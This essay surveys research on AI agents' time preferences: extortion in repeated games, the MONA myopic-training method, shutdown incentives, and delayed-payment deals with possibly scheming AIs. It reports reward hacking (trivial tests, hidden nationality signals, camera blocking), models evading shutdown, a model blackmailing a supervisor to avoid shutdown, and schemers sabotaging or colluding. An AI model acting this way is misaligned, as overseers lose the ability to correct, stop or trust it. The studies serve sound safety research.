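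In some games, Monoli and colleagues deleted the program's defections from the record after round 14. Cooperation did not recover, and they suggest that the models had settled into a pattern of retaliation. But cooperation fell by about 5 percentage points with or without the deletion, so the deletion appears to have had almost no effect. This was not a test of extortion, because the program demanded nothing and offered no relief in return for compliance.

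An extortioner in Press and Dyson's sense does reward compliance. Nobody played this strategy in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, but their data allow a rough prediction of how three models would fare against it. In the last tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, they recorded how often each model cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table combines these rates with the rule of the earlier extortioner that takes three times the target's gain (χ = 3, w = 0.9 and φ = 1/13). Each model is assumed to cooperate in the first round and then keep to its recorded rates.

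| Model | Cooperates after its partner exploits it | Model's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1.50 | 2.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 1.72 | 3.17 |

Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving model, would score the most for itself and also give the extortioner the most. It is the only model against which extortion would yield more than the 3 per round from mutual cooperation. An extortioner would gain less against Gemini because Gemini retaliates readily, although all three models faced the same continuation probability. The prediction is uncertain because the models could see up to 20 earlier moves and might detect that they were always scoring less than the extortioner. Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaping agents did exploit language models, but those models were still learning as they played, so that result doesn't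 settle whether the prediction is right.

A model may not weigh explicit threats at all, as the *Inter-Agent Influence* tests suggest. Meincke and colleagues (2025) put threats in prompts to see whether models would answer difficult test questions more accurately, and found no significant effect on average. But a model gives up nothing by answering a question well. To test whether it gives in to extortion, researchers have to set up a choice in which it would lose something by complying and more by refusing.

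### An experiment that varies both horizon and threat

None of these studies varies both the chance of another round and the threat, so they can't show whether a shorter horizon makes a language model harder to extort. An experiment could test this by combining a blackmail game with the prisoner's dilemma. A scripted threatener would demand points and, if the model refused, take 100 points from it either in the next round or ten rounds later. The same model would also play the prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, with the same chance of another round.

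The harm would have to lapse if the game ended before it was due, because otherwise the continuation probability would not reduce the expected harm. The table shows the most that a model maximising its score should give up, and whether it should cooperate with grim trigger at payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Stated chance of another round | One payment, harm next round | One payment, harm in ten rounds | Payment every round, harm next round | Payment every round, harm in ten rounds | Cooperates with grim trigger |
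|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | almost 0 | 19 | almost 0 | no |
| 60% | 60 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.2 | yes |
| 90% | 90 | 35 | 9 | 3.5 | yes |

Repeated demands would be the best test, because the model should pay most at the middle probability when the harm is one round away. A general tendency to give in or to refuse would not produce that pattern.

To measure the most a model will pay, the researchers could ask it to name a limit before a random draw sets the price. If the price is above the limit, the model refuses to pay and suffers the threatened harm. Otherwise it pays the drawn price rather than its limit, so it gains nothing by understating its limit.

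Several controls would address these problems. The prompt should state how the game ends. Researchers should describe the same odds in more than one way, because Claude 3.5 responded so differently to two descriptions of a single round. They should also hold the visible record fixed and count empty replies as missing. Some games should include the demand without a threat, to show how much the model would give away just to be agreeable.

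Further games could keep the odds of another round constant and change the model's own patience, either by steering it or by putting real delays between rounds. If a model responded to the stated odds but not to these changes, the researchers would have learned how well it follows a probability in a prompt, but not how patient it is. If a model refused every threat at every horizon but cooperated only when the horizon was long, reducing its patience would make it cooperate less without protecting it any further from extortion.

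## Training agents to look only a short way ahead

AI safety researchers have their own reasons for wanting impatient agents. An agent that cares about later outcomes may behave well while people are watching so that it can pursue a different aim once they stop. It may also gather money, computing power or influence that will be useful only later. An agent that gives no weight to the future has no reason to do either. It also has no reason to carry out a threat that would leave it worse off just to protect its reputation, though it would still carry out one that benefits it immediately, such as a threat to sell a secret to a newspaper.

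Writers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, usually discuss agents that care only about the current training episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. *Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that collects stamps and gets a reward at the end of each day for that day's stamps. If it exchanges one message a second with a trading partner, its episode lasts 86,400 rounds, so it could ignore everything after today and still be patient enough for both cooperation and extortion.

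### Cut-off dates and steep discounting

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes giving an AI a utility function that drops to zero at a set date and stays there. Deceiving people takes time to plan, and the benefits take more time to arrive. Suppose a deception would lose the AI 1 unit of utility a day for 30 days and then gain it 1,000 a day. With a cut-off after 20 days, the AI would lose 20 units and gain nothing. The post gives the example of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle would have no use for a plan that benefits it only after the cut-off, and might even describe the plan to its operators for an immediate reward.

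The cut-off has to come before the quickest harmful plan would benefit the AI. With a cut-off after 40 days, the same deception would bring in 10,000. The AI also needs a reliable clock, and the post suggests hardware based on a process such as radioactive decay. But if the cut-off depends on the clock's reading, the AI has a reason to slow the clock. A known end date can also undermine cooperation, as in any game with a known last round.

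Steep discounting avoids a fixed last round. Suppose an AI's weight on future results halves every second, and taking over the world would let it produce 10³⁰ times as much as it can now. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰, a takeover that needs more than about 100 seconds is worth less to it than carrying on as usual. But this assumes that the takeover would interrupt the AI's normal work. If the first step takes nothing away from that work, even a tiny discounted gain is enough reason to take it. An AI can also gather power through a series of quick gains. If it can turn one unit of resources into three by the next round, it does better to invest than to spend whenever its discount factor δ is above one third.

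An impatient AI with a constant discount factor δ has no reason to make itself more patient, because the extra patience would pay off only in a future it hardly values. It could have a reason if it discounted according to the formula that researchers fit to people's choices, in which an amount A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD). With k = 1 per day, an agent prefers 100 today to 150 tomorrow, which is worth only 75 to it. But it prefers 150 in eleven days to 100 in ten, by 12.5 to 9.1. After ten days its preference will have reversed, so it has a reason now to stop its later self from taking the smaller amount, perhaps by changing its own discounting.

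### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a training method that limits how far ahead an agent optimises without giving up long-term plans. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and particularly multi-step hacks, in which an early action sets up a later reward.

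Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise the discounted sum of its present and later rewards. MONA sets δ to 0 and adds an overseer's approval, so the agent learns to maximise only

reward now + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may be a person, a team or another AI. The researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train on the steps separately.

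Suppose an agent first writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough, so easy tests and thorough ones both score 0.9. The program then scores 1.0 on the easy tests or 0.7 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA rewards the first step only for its own score, which is 0.9 either way, so the agent has no reason to make the tests easier, even if the overseer wouldn't notice that it had.

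Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, training gives it an incentive to influence the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The proof also describes only what training rewards, not what the agent will end up wanting. If developers have given a model a character of its own, it may pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded.

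### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tried the test-writing task on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, using 649 programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act like a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests it had not seen.

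In another task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, so it scored above 0.4 with an average penalty from the monitor below 0.002 out of 1. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

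The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect another reward. Agents with longer optimisation horizons cheated in this way more often. In the data released with the study, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. When the researchers started MONA training with an agent that always cheated, the agent unlearned the cheating.

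The overseer's approval must not depend on the action's actual results. In one version of the loan task, the overseer passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based its approval on the copy's decision. The agent soon learned to put hints for the copy in its summaries, and the cheating returned.

### What short-sighted training costs

A perfect overseer would make MONA as good as ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. In their example, the program AlphaGo played a move in the board game Go that top players at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks from those systems were still limited.

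Real overseers may be much worse than the one in Camera Dropbox, which based its approval on a perfect solution to the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that overseer with a model that had learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. In the best version, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and ran most versions only once. The agents may not have learned enough either to cheat or to behave as intended.

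Useful work can also last for days. If an agent takes 10,000 steps to finish a project and gets a reward only at the end, then at the start that reward is worth less than a ten-thousandth of its full value with a δ of 0.999, and 37% with a δ of 0.9999. Ordinary training on such projects therefore requires an agent so patient that distant threats also work on it. MONA avoids this by rewarding each step as it happens, so a project can be long even if the optimisation horizon is short. But someone then has to judge the steps. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but small enough that no single step could be unacceptably dangerous.

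Developers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps before the approval applies. This usually improves performance and increases the risk of cheating, but in one constructed example, looking two steps ahead instead of one lowers the agent's final score from 91 points to −91.

### A MONA agent facing a threat or a repeated exchange

The overseer supplies the foresight, so the overseer's patience can replace the agent's. In the earlier example, a threatener demands 10 and threatens an immediate harm of 40, and new threateners appear in every later round unless the target refuses once. Suppose the agent also plays the usual repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent using grim trigger. The table shows the reward plus approval for each action if the overseer correctly forecasts the action's consequences and discounts them at the overseer's own δ.

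| Overseer's discount factor | Pay the threatener | Refuse | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −40 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | −25 | −40 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | −100 | −40 | 30 | 14 |

In each case, training sets the agent's discount factor, δ, to 0. With a myopic overseer, the agent learns to pay when threatened and to defect. With an overseer whose δ is 0.6, it learns to pay and to cooperate. With an overseer whose δ is 0.9, it learns to cooperate and to refuse payment.

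MONA therefore doesn't protect against distant threats the way impatience does. If a threatener demands 1 and threatens a harm of 5 in ten rounds, a myopic agent ignores it, but an overseer with a δ of 0.9 values that harm at about 1.7 and would train the agent to pay. However, an overseer could mark down every payment to a threatener, whatever consequences it forecasts, which would train the agent to refuse. This is one way to build the target that always refuses without making it patient.

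MONA may do more to stop an agent from becoming an extortionist. The opponent-shaping agents described earlier discovered extortion by optimising over many rounds of another agent's learning. A MONA agent gets no reward for the victim's later payments, so it would learn extortion only if its overseer approved the early steps, which an overseer who wanted the money might do.

Training also can't cover every kind of threat. When a deployed agent meets a new one, it gets no approval signal to guide it and has to rely on what it learned from other cases.

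Farquhar and colleagues ran one test with two agents, but it was inconclusive. The agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to pay more than the other in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary agents to take turns winning for a penny, and MONA agents, which learned from one auction at a time, to compete. The MONA agents competed as expected, but the ordinary agents ended up competing too, after trying to share their limits, hint to each other and even hide information in their opening bids. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up. The test therefore doesn't show whether MONA would prevent price-fixing, or useful cooperation, between agents that could otherwise learn it.

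### Patience and the off switch

An agent's patience also affects whether people can turn it off. The third theorem in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) concerns agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. It states that the more patient such an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether the button is pressed later.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it prefers finding none now and 101 in the next step to finding 50 now and none in the next step. Suppose it is also indifferent between the second option and finding 50 now and then shutting down. It must then prefer finding none now and 101 later to finding 50 now and shutting down, so it will give up 50 facts to keep the shutdown button unpressed. The argument assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, that its preferences are consistent, and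 that they don't depend on which other options are available. An agent that would rather be shut down will likewise make sacrifices to get the button pressed.

If the agent would find 10 facts in every later step, staying in operation is worth 10δ/(1 − δ) facts to it. To keep running, it would give up about 1 fact now at δ = 0.1, 10 at δ = 0.5, 90 at δ = 0.9 and 990 at δ = 0.99. A blackmailer who could press the button could demand the same amounts, provided that giving in once ended the threat.

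Thornley considers impatience a promising remedy but points out that it makes the agent less useful. Any agent patient enough to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later will sometimes accept a loss to influence the shutdown button. Developers would have to make sure that interfering with the button always requires a larger loss than the agent is willing to accept.

Shutdown can also matter to an agent that looks only minutes ahead. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. The models had a task to finish, so this behaviour doesn't require concern for the distant future. An instruction to allow the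 shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening.

Thorstad also describes a test in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Here too, the shutdown was only hours away, so a one-day horizon would not have removed the motive.

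Thorstad doubts that such evidence, or Thornley's first theorem, shows that people would struggle to shut down an agent that was about to cause a catastrophe. An agent may want to keep working and still prefer to stop when someone asks it to, just as a dog may want to eat something but drop it on command. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing may be dangerous. The same reply applies to the third theorem if the agent's goals include obeying such requests. Making the agent more patient would then not necessarily make it resist shutdown.

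Another approach keeps the agent patient but gives it no preference about how long it operates. Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad assesses, trained agents in small grid games to do as well as possible in a game of any given length, but to choose between lengths at random. In one game, the agent has two moves unless it presses a button that adds three more. It presses the button half the time, however many coins it could collect with the extra moves. Thorstad objects that this can reduce performance by an unlimited amount. It also protects only partly against extortion, because an agent that must pay to stay in operation, and that picks each length equally often, will still pay half the time.

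### Restricting long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". It also proposes mandatory reporting and tight government control of the resources needed to build them. It argues that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over.

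A regulator would have to decide which agents to cover. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. These sequences are easier to observe than a planning horizon, but they don't measure how far ahead an agent plans. A MONA agent could take thousands of approved steps without any stake in the later ones, while another agent might send a single threatening email to get a payment next year.

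Restrictions could also put law-abiding users at a disadvantage. In the bargaining model described earlier, an agent with a δ of 0.5 gets at most 10% of the gains against one with a δ of 0.95. Patient agents built illegally could therefore take most of the gains from dealing with other people's agents. Cohen and colleagues' controls on resources are meant to prevent anyone from building such agents, so they would reduce this risk if they worked.

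### How short-term training can produce long-term goals

An agent rewarded only for short-term results may still care about the long term. *Non-myopia stories* describes six ways this can happen. In the simplest, a language model that imitates a business leader may also adopt that person's long-term aims. Training may also favour long-term goals because they are simpler. For example, "collect as many stamps as possible" is shorter than "collect as many stamps as possible before midnight today".

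Selection between agents can have the same effect. Imagine 100 stamp collectors that learn only from each day's stamps. Every 50 days, their developers replace the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. A collector that spends a day preparing to find more stamps later may do badly that day but still be copied. Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of selection sometimes made learners give up a reward in one episode for a larger one in the next. Developers who compare finished models and keep the best may be applying a weaker form of this selection.

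The reward may also contain a forecast. If a programmer rates an AI's changes to an app by guessing how many users they will attract, the AI may learn to estimate the number of future users and try to increase it. MONA's rewards include such forecasts by design. Its safety depends on the agent learning to do what the overseer can see is useful, rather than to pursue more users by any means.

Someone may also pay a myopic agent now to do something whose effects come later. For example, a person who wants money tomorrow could offer the stamp collector stamps today to arrange it. The agent would then work towards an outcome it doesn't care about. A criminal could hire it the same way to prepare a threat, and might not have to offer much, since the agent gives no weight to harm after the episode. Agents at different times might even cooperate without payment, if each believes that its predecessors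 reason as it does and so will have helped it.

Most worryingly, long-term goals might improve an agent's behaviour during training. Suppose a stamp-collecting agent wants only blue stamps, but its developers reward it for collecting all colours. If it cares only about today, it ignores the other colours and scores badly. If it also cares about getting blue stamps next year, it has a reason to collect every colour for now, so that training doesn't change its goal. Training could therefore reward a shift from short-term to long-term goals.

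However, training tends to remove any habit that lowers the current reward. A long-term goal that makes the collector give up stamps today should fade, unless it helps the agent in some other way or appears only after training. No one knows how often the six routes would produce long-term goals in practice, and most of the arguments for these routes are theoretical.

### Checking that an agent is myopic

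A simple test for myopia, discussed on the Alignment Forum, offers an agent a button that gives it 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it, but so does any agent with a discount factor below 0.1 per episode, and so does a patient agent that recognises the test and wants to look myopic.

Refusing to press doesn't prove that an agent is patient, either. Suppose instead that pressing takes 10 points from the agent in every step after the thousandth. A myopic agent that doesn't know which step it is in should refuse if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it has passed the thousandth, because it could lose points immediately.

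Researchers could instead examine the model's internals. The steering experiments described earlier shifted one small model's choices but did not show that it had no other long-term goals, which a safety check would need to establish.

The training process is easier to inspect. A developer can show an auditor that no reward from later steps influenced the training of earlier ones, and that the approval did not depend on outcomes. The auditor would also have to ask how the developer chose between models, since that choice can favour long-term goals even if each model's training did not. Such an audit can rule out some causes of long-term goals, but it can't show that the finished agent has no such goals.

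## Paying an AI system later for cooperating now

If developers can't rule out that an AI system has hidden long-term goals, they could offer to pay it to cooperate. Some researchers propose such deals with systems that may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In return, the system would reveal its real goals or do honest work that it might otherwise sabotage. Most of the money would arrive years later, so the price depends on how steeply the system discounts future rewards.

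### The terms of the deal

Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris describe such a bargain in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). A schemer is an AI that behaves well to hide a different aim. An early schemer has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future, by itself or through a successor.

The developer would donate money to a foundation, earmarked for that AI. Trustees would represent the AI's interests and decide with it how to spend the money, for example on computing time or a cause it favours, but not on anything harmful. The developer would also train the AI on documents about the deal, so that it still knew about the deal in later conversations.

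In return, the AI would show how it is dangerous, for instance by demonstrating that it can reason covertly. It would stop sabotaging safety research, report security holes and reveal any signals that its copies use to collude. It would also not try to take over the company.

An early AI system that is scheming against its developers might accept a deal to be paid later for cooperating now, because more capable systems will soon replace it. It could help a successor seize power, but the successor may have different goals and no reason to repay the favour. It could try to give the successor its own goals, but it would have to do so in secret, and its developers have just failed to give it the goals they wanted even though they could work openly. The people offering the deal, unlike the successor, already exist and can negotiate.

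Payment has to wait because much of the AI's work can't be judged at the time it is done. A developer can confirm a security hole at once, but can't yet tell whether the AI kept its best research ideas to itself. Stastny and colleagues expect that better tools for reading a model's motives will let people settle such questions later, if someone keeps the records. Most of the donation would therefore stay invested in escrow until society is stable enough to investigate. The delay also gives the AI a stake in a future where people remain in control.

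They think that AIs without high discount rates would generally prefer this arrangement, but that it fails with an AI that strongly prefers to use its resources now. The return on the investment would be one reason to prefer it. If the escrow earns 7% a year, $394 grows to about $553 in five years. An AI that discounts at 5% a year values that at $433 today, so it would rather wait than take $394 in cash. At a 10% discount rate, the same payment is worth $343 today, and at 100% it is worth $17.

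### The price of waiting

The figure of $394 comes from Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, who propose training AIs to be cautious about money. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. In their main example, the AI values a wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the first few hundred dollars account for nearly all of it.

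Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it practically unlimited wealth and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Rebelling is then worth 0.5. If it cooperates, it sees a 51% chance that people will pay the promised x dollars. Cooperating is better if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5, or x > 100 ln 51 ≈ 393.18.

An offer of $394 is therefore enough. A risk-neutral AI would require more than half the universe, even if it trusted the offer completely.

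The $394 is a present value. If the AI discounts at a yearly rate r and the money comes after n years, the developer must promise (1 + r)ⁿ times as much. For a payment five years away, a 10% rate multiplies the amount by about 1.61, to $633. A 100% rate, which means a discount factor of 0.5 per year, multiplies it by 32, to about $12,600.

| Yearly discount rate | Discount factor per year | Paid after one year | Paid after five years | Paid after ten years |
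|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | $397 | $413 | $434 |
| 10% | 0.91 | $432 | $633 | $1,020 |
| 50% | 0.67 | $590 | $2,986 | $22,700 |
| 100% | 0.5 | $786 | $12,600 | $403,000 |

An AI company could afford any of these sums for a single system. But if each running copy cares only about its own money, the company has to pay every copy. A less cautious AI also costs far more. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that needs $3.94 million now. If it were paid five years later, it would need about $6.3 million at an annual discount rate of 10%, and $126 million at 100%.

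For an AI whose weight on the future halves every month, the original $394 would have to grow to about 450 quintillion dollars after five years, which nobody could pay. But such an AI would discount a takeover that took five years just as steeply, so the developer would not have to pay it to forgo one. The developer could get honest work from it only by paying promptly.

Wages are less sensitive to impatience than a single late payment. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a wage of about 10 cents a day is worth $394 to an AI with a discount rate of 10%. At a rate of 100%, the wage must be about 75 cents a day to be worth the same. This increase in the discount rate multiplies the required daily wage by about seven and the required single payment after five years by about twenty. They suggest a prompt lump sum for a single act such as revealing misalignment, wages for continuing work, and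 late payment for research that is hard to judge. Audits, or a second AI that criticises the first one's work, could allow some of the late payments to be made sooner.

### When no payment is large enough

In the earlier models, it made no difference whether an agent gave a future payoff little weight because it was impatient or because the payoff might never come. The reason matters a lot for a risk-averse AI, because a bigger payment can compensate it for waiting but not always for the risk of never being paid.

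If p is the chance that people pay and q is the chance that rebellion succeeds, the example AI's price for cooperating is 100 ln(p/(p − q)). With q at 50%, the price is $81 if the AI is 90% sure of being paid and $393 if it is 51% sure. If it is 50% sure or less, no payment is enough.

Suppose the AI starts out 90% sure of being paid but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that something, such as the company's collapse, will void the promise. It is then 53% confident in a payment due in five years, and its price is $283 before any discounting. If the payment is due in six years, its confidence falls to 48%, and it turns down every offer, however patient it is.

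Stastny and colleagues regard this kind of doubt as the main obstacle. An AI has no legal standing to enforce a contract, and its developer controls much of what it sees and may have trained it on invented facts. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because the developer may learn that it is misaligned and then pay nothing. They recommend that developers pay immediately whenever an AI can show at once that the deal has improved its behaviour. Doing so would build a record of kept promises.

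### Could someone else outbid the developer?

An outsider might offer the AI money to steal data or sabotage its work. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would trust its developer more, since the outsider might not pay and the offer might be a test. If the AI thinks the developer's $394 has a 51% chance of arriving and the outsider's payment has at most a 50% chance, it stays with the developer, no matter how much the outsider promises.

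This works only if the developer has raised its offer to make up for the delay. Suppose it promises $394 in five years to an AI that discounts at 100% a year. The promise is worth about $12 to the AI today, so an outsider that the AI trusts only 50% can outbid the developer by offering $13 promptly. The AI would also rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 now than wait for the developer's payment. Thornley and MacAskill warn that too much risk aversion leads to such petty theft, and impatience has the same effect.

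The outsider could also pay in advance, which removes the doubt about whether the money will come. For the example AI, $72 in hand is worth more than any sum it is only 51% sure of receiving, even if the AI is perfectly patient. The outsider then risks the AI keeping the money and doing nothing, and the AI risks its developer finding the money and taking it away. Still, a developer who only promises to pay later is in a weak position against a rival who pays in advance.

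### Threats against a risk-averse AI

The reply about outsiders does not cover threats. The AI's utility can never rise above 1, however large the gain, but there is no limit to how far a loss can lower it. Losing $1,000, for example, gives it a utility of about −22,000. An outsider can therefore make up for a lack of trust with a bigger threat, though not with a bigger offer.

Suppose an outsider demands an act of sabotage that would cost the AI its developer's payment, and threatens a loss of L dollars if it refuses. The developer's promise is worth $394 today and the AI trusts it 51%. If t is the chance that the outsider carries out the threat, the AI gives in when

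t × (e^(0.01L) − 1) > 1.

The table shows how likely the AI must think the harm is before it gives in. For harm that comes later, L is the discounted value of the loss.

| Threatened loss | Harm at once | Harm in five years, AI discounts at 10% | Harm in five years, AI discounts at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.7% | 4.7% | never gives in |
| $1,000 | 0.005% | 0.2% | never gives in |
| $2,000 | 1 in 485 million | about 1 in 250,000 | never gives in |

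Impatience protects an AI only against delayed threats, and the outsider can make up for the delay by threatening a larger loss, just as the developer can by offering a larger payment. A threatened loss of $10,000 in five years would sway the most impatient AI in the table if it believed the loss had a 5% chance of happening.

Offering the AI more money hardly helps, because the promise is already worth nearly as much as it can be when the AI trusts it 51%. Increasing that trust does help: if the AI were 99% sure of receiving a very large payment, it would give in to the immediate $1,000 threat only if it thought the chance of the harm was more than about 0.45%.

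These figures assume that the AI can lose more than it owns, so the threat has to target something else the AI cares about. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared only about its own payments would be much safer from threats, since the worst a threatener could do is take those payments away, and the AI would lose them anyway by giving in.

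Payment offers some protection against threats even to an AI with wider concerns, because it can use the money to soften a catastrophe. Thornley and MacAskill estimate that an AI more than 90% sure of receiving and spending its pay during a catastrophe would follow instructions that made the catastrophe about ten times as likely. At 99.9%, it would tolerate a thousandfold increase. But if the catastrophe was very unlikely to begin with, even a weak threat might multiply its probability by more than that.

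The escrow also exposes the AI to threats. Someone could threaten to tell the trustees, falsely, that the AI sabotaged its work. For an AI that discounts at 100%, a promise of $12,600 is worth $394 at the start and the full amount on the day of payment, so the threatener does best to wait until payment is near. If the AI really has taken a bribe, whoever paid it can threaten to reveal this and, like the blackmailer with a file, demand more later.

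### Making machines impatient on purpose

In an older online exchange about AI, one participant proposed that machines should discount their future rewards sharply so that people could influence them through trade. An impatient machine would spend what it earned and come back to work for more, whereas a patient one might save and invest its earnings, leaving people with little influence over it.

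The proposal assumes that people's wishes will change in ways programmers can't foresee, so people will need to keep some influence over machines. The reward should be something only people can provide, perhaps just praise. Sharp discounting would then stop a machine from displeasing people now to get more praise later.

Prompt rewards work well for an impatient AI system. Even at a discount rate of 100% a year, a reward delayed by a day loses only about 0.2% of its value. By Thornley's theorem about patience and shutdown, impatience should also make the system less willing to make sacrifices to influence its off switch. But the people steering it would have to judge its work quickly, and anyone else who could supply the rewards could steer it too.

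The same participant wanted machines to discount people's welfare at the rate people use, even if they discount their own rewards at a different rate. Otherwise, the mismatch between people's rate and the machine's would create openings for threats. Suppose people discount at 5% a year and a machine that cares about them discounts their welfare at 100%. A harm of 100 to people in ten years' time counts as 61 for them now but only 0.1 for the machine. The machine could therefore threaten them with a terrible future and lose almost nothing by its own reckoning.

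A machine that discounted people's welfare much more slowly than they do could instead threaten to delay a benefit to them. If it discounted at 0.1% a year, delaying a benefit of 100 by ten years would reduce its present value by 39 for people and by 1 for the machine. If the machine discounted at the same rate as people and cared about their welfare as much as they do, it would lose as much as they would from carrying out either threat.

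Another participant replied that power matters more than discounting. A powerful machine would soon own everything worth trading and could remove any means people had of punishing it. Since it would probably achieve its goals at any discount rate, people should make sure those goals match their own. Such a machine could respect people's time preferences without having any itself.

This reply is convincing for an AI that is nearly certain to win a conflict. In Thornley and MacAskill's formula, too, no wage is enough once the chance of a successful rebellion exceeds the chance of payment. They hope instead to trade with weaker AIs and use those AIs' work to align the stronger ones. The discount rate still affects how much the weaker AIs would need to be paid.

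### Promises to and from a much stronger AI

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to honour a deal it made when it was weak. It probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake, and people could no longer punish it for breaking its word. Even a sincere promise might not bind the AI later, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

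Patience doesn't solve this problem. If an AI is strong enough to keep exploiting its partner whatever the partner does, grim trigger can't deter it, and the AI does better by cheating at every discount factor.

The essay concedes that two AIs able to read each other's programs could make binding deals. Its authors' institute built simple programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove that it will cooperate with them. People can't inspect an AI this way, so they are like buyers who can't tell a working used car from a broken one. If a working car is worth $10,000, a broken one is worth nothing and the price is $8,000, buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. A dealer who notices that the buyer can't tell the difference will offer the broken cars.

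This objection applies less to a deal with an early schemer than to a deal in which people release an AI in return for a share of the future. The schemer works first and people pay afterwards, so mainly the AI has to trust the other side. The essay also accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals. But people can rely on an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover only to the extent that the AI would still have reasons to keep it once it had the chance, and a stronger successor that seized control would have no reason to pay out the earlier AI's savings.

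Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for such reasons in continuing trade. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer whose AI shares 40% of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist, and the developer has a reason to act before the AI can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to disable the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

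They argue that a treaty between the two sides would not help, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side could not sue. Legal penalties would do little to deter the AI, since it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be switched off would not be credible either, because people can't convincingly promise to keep respecting it as AIs become more capable.

They propose instead that AIs with human-level abilities should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. An attack would end the trade, and over time the gains from trade could far exceed what either side would get by attacking.

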